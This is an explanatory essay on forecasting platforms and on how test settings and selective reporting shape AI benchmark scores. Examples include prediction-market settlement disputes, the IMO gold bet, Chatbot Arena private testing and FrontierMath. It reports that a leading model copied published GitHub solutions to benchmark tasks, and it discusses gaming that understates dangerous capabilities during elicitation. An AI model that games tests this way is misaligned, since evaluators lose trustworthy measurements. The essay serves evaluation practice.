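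In March 2025, Polymarket ran a market worth over $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. The vote to settle it came out as yes, although nobody had confirmed a deal. By one estimate, a single holder using three accounts cast a quarter of the votes. Since that isn't a majority, many others must also have voted yes, either because they believed it was right or because they expected it to win. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented" but did not give refunds.

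### Kalshi and its contracts

Kalshi protects traders most firmly against changing terms. The part of its rulebook reprinted in *Fractional Shares* (2026), a CFTC filing, fixes a contract's specifications from the first day of trading, with a few exceptions. For example, Kalshi has separate emergency rules and can close a contract early once the event has happened (Kalshi, 2025).

Fixed contract wording still leaves room for interpretation, and the exchange decides what it means. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that the company determines each outcome from the contract's rules and the source named in them. An Outcome Review Committee can take over hard cases, but only Kalshi can start a review, "at its sole discretion". Traders can complain by email or on Discord. In January 2026, Kalshi incorrectly settled several markets on American football teams' wins and at first gave the winning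 traders only their stakes back. It paid them in full after a journalist's report drew more than a million views.

A month later Kalshi and Polymarket reached different verdicts on whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show. She had danced on stage and seemed to mouth some lyrics. Kalshi's rules counted singing and dancing, but not dancing in the background. Kalshi declared the outcome unclear and settled at the last traded price, which gave "yes" holders 26 cents and "no" holders 74 cents. Polymarket relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting and paid "yes" holders the full dollar.

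Settling at the last price was less neutral than it looks, because by then the price partly reflected traders' guesses about how Kalshi would rule. Kalshi had also used this method to settle a $21.7 million market related to Iran after a death. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the exchange asked to add the practice to its general rulebook days after halting trading in that market.

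| Platform | Who could gain from a reading | Can the criteria change after opening? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Forecasters, but not the staff who decide | Staff can clarify if it is fair to earlier forecasters | Forecasters, in points and prizes |
| Manifold | The creator, who may have bet | The creator can reword the question | Traders, in play money |
| Polymarket | Token holders who have also bet | The company can clarify but not change the intent | Traders, and whoever loses a bond |
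| Kalshi | Traders, while the exchange earns fees either way | Fixed from the first day, with exceptions | Traders |

### The Mathematical Olympiad market

In late 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests up to 2025 could win gold in that contest, and he put Yudkowsky's estimate at 16% or more.

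Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility on whether there would be a gold medal. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so a gold medal would double the weight observers should give him relative to Christiano. Without one, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky would rise by about a tenth (0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.10).

Yudkowsky and Christiano had borrowed most of their terms from an existing challenge, which required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky considered this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and predicted instead "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Unlike Christiano's version, that phrase could cover an AI built in October 2025 that solved the July contest's problems without having seen them.

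The Manifold market on the bet would resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, even though Yudkowsky would benefit from a yes. In early 2025, traders argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. One trader, who thought it couldn't, bought 10,000 mana of "no". Christiano then said on the market's page that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

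Before that contest, when the price was 45%, he posted a long statement of how he would decide. The AI would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems and get no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. If it didn't disclose the running time and its method seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume it had exceeded the time limit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed a win from a later attempt, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

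*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's graders certified Google's result. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers and reported keeping to the time limits. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed in advance. He pointed out that students who might otherwise miss bronze could reliably win gold if they had extra time, or if their team leader submitted only the best of six attempts.

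Christiano's statement had covered both of those points, and Manifold's price jumped to 93%. Commenters on the original bet were still divided. One thought the result satisfied "technical capability", while another thought it didn't yet meet the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Manifold didn't resolve the market until 9 December.

A companion market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025), resolved no on 29 July. OpenAI's model was experimental, and Google was only about to give its own to trusted testers. But another team reported solving five problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, by leading it through many extra steps. The criteria required credible evidence that outsiders had used a public model to produce gold-winning solutions. A lenient judge could have accepted that report and resolved the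 market yes.

### One leaderboard with different winners

Naming a leaderboard as the resolution source avoids most arguments about what an AI can do, but a question still needs rules for how to use the leaderboard's scores. Several markets in 2025 were about which company had the best model according to the Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site can adjust its scores for style, because long or neatly formatted answers tend to attract votes.

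Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces the terms of a Polymarket market that used the scores without the adjustment, and its *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces those of a parallel market that used the adjusted scores. Under both sets of terms, a tie would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically. A similar market on Manifold (2025) allowed joint winners. The market's creator, who also planned to bet, noted that Google and OpenAI were then tied for first. If that tie had held at the deadline, Polymarket would have paid Google's backers in full and OpenAI's backers nothing, while Manifold would have split the win between the two companies.

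Alphabetical order is a good rule for a market, even though it has nothing to do with which model is better, because traders can allow for it in the price and nobody can adjust it later.

### Questions that AI writes and resolves

Platforms are also starting to have the option of letting AI write the questions and decide the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that does both. In autumn 2025, AI agents with web access drew one to seven rough questions from each of 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents then added precise criteria, producing 14,073 questions.

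Separate verifier agents then checked each question. One rated whether research and good judgement would help a forecaster, another whether the wording was ambiguous, and a third whether an AI could find the answer. A question needed the top rating from all three. A fourth agent made a quick forecast to identify trivial questions, but found so few that the researchers kept them. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the total.

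In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and one running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. A human expert also resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The expert would have annulled three and found four errors by the system, which had answered two questions wrongly and failed to annul two others. To allow for the small sample, the researchers in effect added two questions when calculating each rate, one that counted toward it and one that didn't. This gives an annulment rate of (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, and an error rate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%.

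There is fairly weak evidence that the AI-written questions are better than those on Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The 95% interval for the AI system runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus' rate. The AI's questions also lasted three months at most, whereas many on Metaculus run for years, so their sources have far longer to disappear. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the AI's questions rated 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues measured no error rate for Metaculus' staff, so the AI's 4.9% error rate can't be compared with a human one.

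The saving in labour is clearer. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance, so would have needed about 325 hours to resolve all 1,499. AI resolvers also have no bets on the outcome and can apply the same instructions to every question, but they aren't perfectly consistent. Two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the differently prompted one on about 100.

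Identical copies of an agent also make the same mistakes. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five names related to Venezuela to its sanctions lists. The answer was in a searchable database, but the Gemini agents wrongly concluded from a lack of search results that it hadn't happened. More copies would only have added votes for the wrong answer. The Gemini agents also annulled too few questions. A 3.9% annulment rate implies about 58, but they would have annulled none on their own, and the system with Opus annulled five.

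Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the study, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A model that misreads a question in the same way when forecasting and when resolving gets a better score than it should. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if about 4% of the resolutions were wrong, Gemini's Brier score on those questions would have to be nearly 0.4 better than GPT-5's on average to produce a difference of 0.015 overall.

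These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably search databases better. But no model can determine what a question's author meant by "publicly accessible" if the author never decided.

### What annulment does to a track record

Metaculus says it annuls, or cancels, ambiguous questions mainly to avoid penalizing forecasters unfairly. If two forecasters read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, resolving the question as yes or no will give one of them a bad score for no fault in their forecasting.

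Cancelled questions aren't a random sample, however, as with the ones AI Digest planned to drop from its survey. Metaculus warns about questions with no clear way to resolve no, which in practice end in a yes or an annulment. This can make a good forecaster look bad. Let p be the probability of the event, and let a be the share of "no" outcomes that the platform annuls. If it never annuls a "yes", the share of scored questions that resolve yes is:

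p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − a))

If a platform has 100 questions, each with a true probability of 30%, and annuls half of the "no" outcomes, it scores 30 yeses and 35 noes, so 46% of the scored questions resolve yes. A forecaster who correctly said 30% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.27 on those 65 questions, while one who said 46% gets a better (lower) score of about 0.25. If all 100 questions counted, the first forecaster would score 0.21 and the second 0.24.

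AI questions may be especially prone to this, because developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models approach a perfect score. If a platform then annuls the questions that relied on it, forecasters who badly underestimated AI could avoid some of their worst forecasting scores.

Some platforms use partial payouts instead. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that a creator should be able to decide that an event "counts as 75% YES" and pay out accordingly. That keeps the question in everyone's record, but a creator who has bet on yes can choose 75% when 60% would be just as defensible. Polymarket once split a market on government spending cuts 50–50 after data changed on the source the market named. Under an even split, someone who paid 80 cents for a share gets 50 cents back. In this case, though, Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* reports that traders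 got all their losses back.

A platform that cancels questions can limit the damage by publishing each one with its final forecasts and the reason for cancelling it. Anyone comparing forecasters could then score the cancelled questions first as yes and then as no, and check whether the ranking changes.

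## How test settings change an AI system's score

Many AI forecasts depend on a benchmark score, and whoever runs the benchmark has to make a series of choices before there is a score to report. Most of these choices have more than one reasonable answer. They come up in roughly this order:

| Step | What the tester has to choose |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which release to test, and how much reasoning effort to allow |
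| Prompt | How to word the question, label the options and ask for the answer |
| Tools | Which software to run the model in, and whether it can use the web |
| Limits | How much time, text and memory each task may use |
| Attempts | How many tries to allow, and whether to report the first, the average or the best |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Whether to count them as wrong, retry them or leave them out |
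| Scoring rule | How to read the answer, and whether to give partial credit or penalise guessing |
| Judge | Which person or model grades answers that have no fixed key |
| Excluded tasks | Which faulty, leaked or too-easy tasks to drop |

### Model, prompt and tools

Differences in model version or effort setting can make scores hard to compare. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at its "high" effort setting and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at "xhigh". Astra solved 96.9% of the software tasks and Sol 95.5%, but the gap might differ at equal effort. Vaccaro adds that a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name.

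Prompt wording often has little effect on scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested three models on questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU using four equivalent prompts, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. But Messing also cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

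Searching for the best prompt can be unreliable because the top scorer may change with the sample of test questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of questions from each benchmark. With 200 maths problems per sample, the rankings for one model, Phi-3, agreed closely (an average correlation of 0.91), yet three different prompts came first across the five samples. For another model, Mistral, a different prompt came first in each of five samples of 200 MMLU questions. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the order of the good ones depended largely on which questions happened to be sampled.

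The harness can make a bigger difference on tasks where the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

A company's own tool doesn't always help its model, though. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks, compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that works with any model. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% with the simple harness and 69.8% with Claude Code. The difference is three tasks, so it may be partly chance.

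Web access can let a model look up the answers. While preparing the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 were nearly 16% of the 731 tasks then in the benchmark.

### Limits, attempts and refusals

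ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an AI agent does by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic tried six levels of computing resources and found that scores differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before, so the resource limit affected how difficult the test was.

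As of version 4.0, Terminal-Bench allows eight hours per task, and the leading models rarely run out of time. But generous limits hide differences in efficiency. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on its leaderboard run, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7^5), and a 0.2% chance of succeeding on all five. All three figures describe the same model, and which one matters depends on the use. One success in five may be enough for a programmer who can check the results, but a hospital probably needs more consistent success.

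Scores also vary between runs with the same settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A score based on a single run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

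Testers can count refusals as failures or leave them out, as with unreadable answers. The guidelines of ARC Evals, the group now called METR, also allow testers to count a run as a success if only an easily removed obstacle, such as a refusal, stopped it. A model that solves 70 of 100 tasks and refuses 10 on ethical grounds would then score 80%, instead of the 70% it would get if refusals counted as failures. This makes sense when testers want to know what the model could do for someone who had trained it not to refuse.

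Unreadable answers can turn a trivial difference between prompts into a large one. Messing tested a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. As a result, many answers ran too long and were cut off. Without that prompt, wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Including it and marking the incomplete answers wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

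### The scoring rule

Multiple-choice tests leave room for interpretation even though every question has one correct option, because there are two common ways to determine the model's answer. A tester can read the answer that the model writes, or calculate the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and take the most probable.

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) compared test settings on 12 open models from four families. Each model answered the same 3,679 questions from four benchmarks under 26 configurations. Of these, 24 used the written answer and covered every combination of six orders of the answer options and four prompt formats. The other two used probabilities. Nothing else varied, and Parupudi chose only settings that evaluators use.

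Gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them won only once, by one and three questions. The other two had large leads. Gemma4-31b won all 12 configurations that labelled the options with plain or bracketed letters, and qwen3-14b won all six that used digits, so changing the labels from letters to digits was enough to change which model came first.

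Changing the scoring method affected results more than changing the prompt format or the order of the options. On average, 31% of questions stayed correct under all the scoring methods, compared with 40% across prompt formats and 60% across option orders. Some of that effect probably arises because probability scoring suits certain models badly. It produced the lowest score in the study, 28%, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Parupudi accepts that someone who considers this method illegitimate for chat models would drop two configurations and see a smaller effect, though the comparison between letters and digits would remain.

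Parupudi claims that neighbouring models on the leaderboard were practically tied on the questions both answered consistently. This result is partly due to a strict definition of consistency, which required a model to get a question right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. One ill-suited configuration could therefore exclude most of the test's questions. Each pair of models was compared on between 72 and 336 questions, so the ties are weak evidence that the models are equally good.

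A tester can also change what earns points. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) scored 31 models on three benchmarks using six marking schemes from education. In one, negative marking, a model can decline to answer, and a wrong answer on a four-option question loses a third of a point. Random guessing gains nothing on average, since 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0. In another, the model keeps trying until it finds the right answer, earning a full point on the first try, two-thirds on the second, one-third on the third and nothing on the fourth.

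Negative marking changed the ranking of models little compared with ordinary scoring. Letting models answer until correct, or asking them to eliminate wrong options, changed it more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. These schemes reward different abilities, such as recovering from a mistake, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong. The answer-until-correct ranking was often the closest to the Arena's, which is based on user votes.

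### The judge

Testers increasingly use another AI model to judge open-ended answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) examined the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that scores a model by comparing its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both models' answers the same, and had GPT-4.1 judge them under eight sets of instructions. Each set used one of two sets of criteria and one of two output formats, and either included or omitted a description of the task. Yorke ran each version at least twice on the same day, at temperature zero.

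Three runs with the default instructions gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, 21% of the individual verdicts changed between one run and another, but the totals stayed similar because changes in one direction mostly cancelled changes in the other. Scores on the leaderboard were so close together that these small differences would have put the model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28.

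Telling the judge to put accuracy first moved the score by only half a point but changed 27% of the verdicts. Asking for a verdict without reasoning lowered the score by 4.1 points, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. This version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Only about a quarter of the prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs. A judge like this may be good enough to compare two models but not to decide whether a particular answer is safe.

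Replacing the judge can affect a score more than rewording its instructions. In Messing's analysis of the AILuminate safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Averaging several judges' scores reduces this uncertainty but doesn't correct an error the judges share.

### Dropping and repairing tasks

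Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and dropped 89. The most common fault in the instructions was leaving out something the tests required. In one task, two AI set-ups followed the instructions and reported the name "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample".

They also published results for a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set, by 94.9% to 93.2%, but lost on the hard tasks, by 59% to 88%. Someone could reasonably drop the easy tasks because nearly every model solves them, and doing so would reverse the two models' ranking.

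Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks in version 4.0, including two because of refusals and two that all the latest models solved every time. Its version numbers now show whether a change requires a new run, only a regrade of old runs, or neither. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) follows a stricter rule and never removes a question because of how a model answered it.

### Why some studies find small effects

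The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the more alarming results. It tested 15 models on summarising 850 EU legal documents, using three prompts that ranged from generic to very specific. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

A prompt effect of 0.034 is small for someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but it is larger than the gap between two models that are 0.02 apart. Some models moved by as many as seven places because scores in the middle of the table were so close. Switching prompts reversed the order of about 16% of model pairs on average, based on Dalerci and colleagues' rank correlations. A typical configuration in Parupudi's study reversed about 29%.

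Many of the largest effects come from settings that stop a model from performing as well as it can, such as a prompt that leads to cut-off answers or too little memory to finish a task. Testers can often catch these problems by reading a sample of the failures. Once the problems are fixed, the remaining choices may move a score by only a few points, but that is still enough to decide many comparisons between leading models.

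### Picking the best of ten

Small variations become a problem when someone tries many configurations and reports only the best score. Suppose the scores of ten configurations differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The average will be close to the model's true score, but the highest will usually be above it.

Messing gives the expected gain as E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ, where K is the number of configurations, σ is the standard deviation of their scores, and each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. For ten independent draws, the expected maximum is about 1.54, so if σ is 1.8 points, the expected best score is 1.54 × 1.8, or about 2.8 points, above the mean.

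| Configurations tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Expected gain if σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |

When only the best of several tries is reported, most of the gain comes from the first few. A model whose true score is 70% would have a reported score of about 72.8% after ten tries. An equally good model tested once would score higher only one time in eleven, since each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest.

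Running the winning configuration again on new questions would show whether its gain was luck, because a lucky gain would disappear. Averaging over several judges and prompts also helps. Messing calculated how much a developer could gain on the Arena's rating scale by entering 27 variants of a model and keeping the best. With one AI judge and one prompt, the expected gain was 56 points, but averaging over three judges and five prompts cut it to 32.

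### What error bars leave out

An error bar usually shows how much a score might change with a different sample of questions. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. A score of 70% on 500 questions therefore has an interval of about ±4 points, which helps readers avoid making too much of a two-point lead.

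Adding questions narrows the interval but doesn't remove the effect of the settings. With 10,000 questions, the same formula gives ±0.9 points. Suppose that switching harnesses moves a model's score relative to competing models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is Messing's estimate for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Including that error, the interval is about ±8 points for 500 questions and still about ±7 for 10,000.

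Some published error bars are narrower still, because they reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, intervals of this kind did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of adjacently ranked models. When Messing accounted for differences in tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Error bars also don't reflect how the tester chose the result. If a developer publishes the best of ten runs as 72.8% ± 4, the interval is centred on a lucky score, and readers can't learn anything from it about the other nine runs.

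### When the best score is the right one

Someone testing for a dangerous ability should look for the highest score they can get from the model. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with ordinary settings, and 55% after an engineer works for a week on its prompts and tools. An attacker could make the same improvements, so 55% is the better guide to the danger, and 20% would understate it.

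The work that produces the higher score is called elicitation. ARC Evals recommends that evaluators start with the best-performing version of the model and its tools, then improve it on a set of practice tasks. On the real test, it recommends fixing failures unrelated to ability, such as software bugs, but leaving the kinds of failures that evaluators tried and failed to fix on the practice tasks. ARC Evals describes these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

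Choosing the best of several runs may still overstate the ability through luck, but overstating it is safer than understating it when the aim is to rule out danger. A company that hopes for a low score is tempted to understate the ability. Under the guidelines, decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should therefore never lower the total, and a significant fall counts as evidence of gaming.

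Even strong elicitation doesn't give an upper bound on a system's capability, since someone else may find a better method. ARC Evals asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and recommends that another team try to improve it.

Comparing models requires equal effort. If one model gets a week of engineering and another gets the default prompt, the result mostly measures the engineering. Equal effort can mean using the same harness for every model or spending the same amount of work adapting a harness to each, and the two can produce different rankings. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% with Claude Code, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 83.2% with OpenAI's Codex. With the Terminus 2 harness, Fable 5 scored 80.5% and fell behind GPT-5.5.

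Entrants to the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard had to run each task five times and couldn't change the limits on time or memory, but they could choose their harness, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) explains. Each score therefore measures a model and harness together, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports the results that way.

A report can keep the two purposes separate by publishing two scores. The first would use the same harness, limits and number of attempts for every model, and only this score would appear in rankings. The second would show the best result after elicitation, along with the number of configurations tried, the cost of the work and whether the testers used separate practice tasks. *SWE-Serve* does something similar on a small scale. It uses the same harness to rank every model, and separately reports the two leading models' results with their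 makers' tools.

### Multiverse analysis

When several settings are defensible, a tester can test the system under each one and report every result. Psychologists call this multiverse analysis. The tester lists the reasonable options at each step, combines them, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs the rest. A chart of the results from lowest to highest, called a specification curve, shows whether a conclusion holds under nearly all combinations or only a few.

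Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring in a multiverse analysis of 2,430 specifications, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could report these results selectively and still appear thorough, for example by announcing consistent, human-like anchoring "across three models from different families and architectures". Vaccaro's nine models come from three families, so there are up to 27 ways to choose one model from each. With 270 combinations of the other settings, the researcher could have as many as 7,290 three-model comparisons to choose from.

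A multiverse can be smaller than that. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* repeats its main analysis with three prompts chosen beforehand, and requires its conclusions to hold after accounting for the variation between prompts. In Messing's safety example, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find which choices matter, so testers can spend their money on those.

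Somebody still has to decide which settings are defensible. Messing excluded the prompt that produced cut-off answers because it changed the task, while Parupudi kept the probability scoring that left one model's score near the level of guessing. Both decisions are reasonable, and both greatly affected the results. The number of settings of each kind matters too, because ten nearly identical prompts can outweigh one very different harness in an average. A developer who dislikes a result could add a few poor settings to widen the range and make the result look unreliable.

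## Which results are reported and what is claimed from them

After scoring a model, a developer still chooses which scores to publish, what to compare them with, and how broad a claim to make. It can make all three choices in its own favour without changing any scores.

Critics have catalogued 44 questionable practices in machine-learning research, most of them in three groups. Contamination means that test material influenced the model. Cherry-picking means choosing the runs, benchmarks or competitors that make a model look good, or putting less work into tuning the competitors. Misreporting includes leaving out bad results and making general claims from narrow tests. The critics thought 26 of the 44 could plausibly happen by accident. They did not measure how often any of the practices happens, so the length of the list is little evidence of how inflated published scores are.

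### Private testing on the Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, lets developers enter unreleased models under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted these private entries using records of Arena contests from January to March 2025. Google had 10. Meta had 27, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Developers didn't have to publish the scores, so a company could test many versions and release the one that did best.

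In early April, a Llama 4 model called Maverick reached second place on the Arena, which puzzled users who had tried it and thought it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason is that the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one Meta had released.

The two sides disagree about how much a company gains by picking its best version. On the Arena's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but one part of their paper reports about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena's *Our response* objected that the size of the gain came from a spread of scores the researchers had chosen and had nothing to do with real Arena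 data.

That objection is correct. By the usual formula for the best of several tries, the two results imply that the versions' scores had standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. The Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. That is roughly the chance error in a rating based on 3,000 votes. The Arena's estimate therefore applies to versions that are almost equally good, and the gain would be larger if the versions differed more in quality.

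Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real Arena by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. They do, so the gap is probably luck, but with errors of that size, a developer who can keep the higher of two scores still gains about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

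The Arena's other defence was that luck affects a score less as new votes arrive after release, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Both points are fair, provided the public gets the model that was tested. But new votes don't undo a choice based on what Arena voters like, and a version they prefer may be no better at writing code. The Arena had also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This answer disappointed Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, because a company could still see dozens of scores before choosing which model to release.

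Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Cohere, which employed most of the people who wrote the paper, competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the Arena showed its models to users too rarely. The Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as that developer had capacity for, and that the Arena had helped Cohere test nine.

Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The Arena promised a weaker rule. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

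Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said as he was leaving the company that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could therefore have been accurate for the model that produced it, even though no single model produced them all.

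### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI tested it and published a score of about 10% on 18 April, as Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3*.

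| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release o3 | Released o3, tuned for chat and speed |
| Computing power | "Aggressive" | Lower |
| Harness | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own |
| Problems | Probably the 180 in the November 2024 set | 290 in the February 2025 set |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

OpenAI had disclosed the main difference. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power while working on its answers. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. A careful reader in December could therefore have expected something like the April result.

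Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests a stronger harness, more computing power and different problems as possible reasons for the gap, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The change of problems probably can't explain all of it. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if the 290 included all 180 older problems and all 29 correct answers were on those, the released model would have scored only 16% on the older set.

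OpenAI and Epoch AI also got different scores for a smaller model, o3-mini. With high reasoning effort and a Python tool, it solved over 32% of the problems in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's comment on OpenAI's numbers: "We lack full insight into their methods."

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 gives a cleaner comparison, because its makers ran both tests on the same semi-private set of puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes their scores for the pre-release o3, which were 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Since the puzzles were the same, the drop must come mostly from differences in the model and the computing power.

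OpenAI also had ties to the benchmark that few people knew about before the record score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. OpenAI's funding became public on the day it announced the score. People who took FrontierMath for a wholly independent test would have wanted to know this, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

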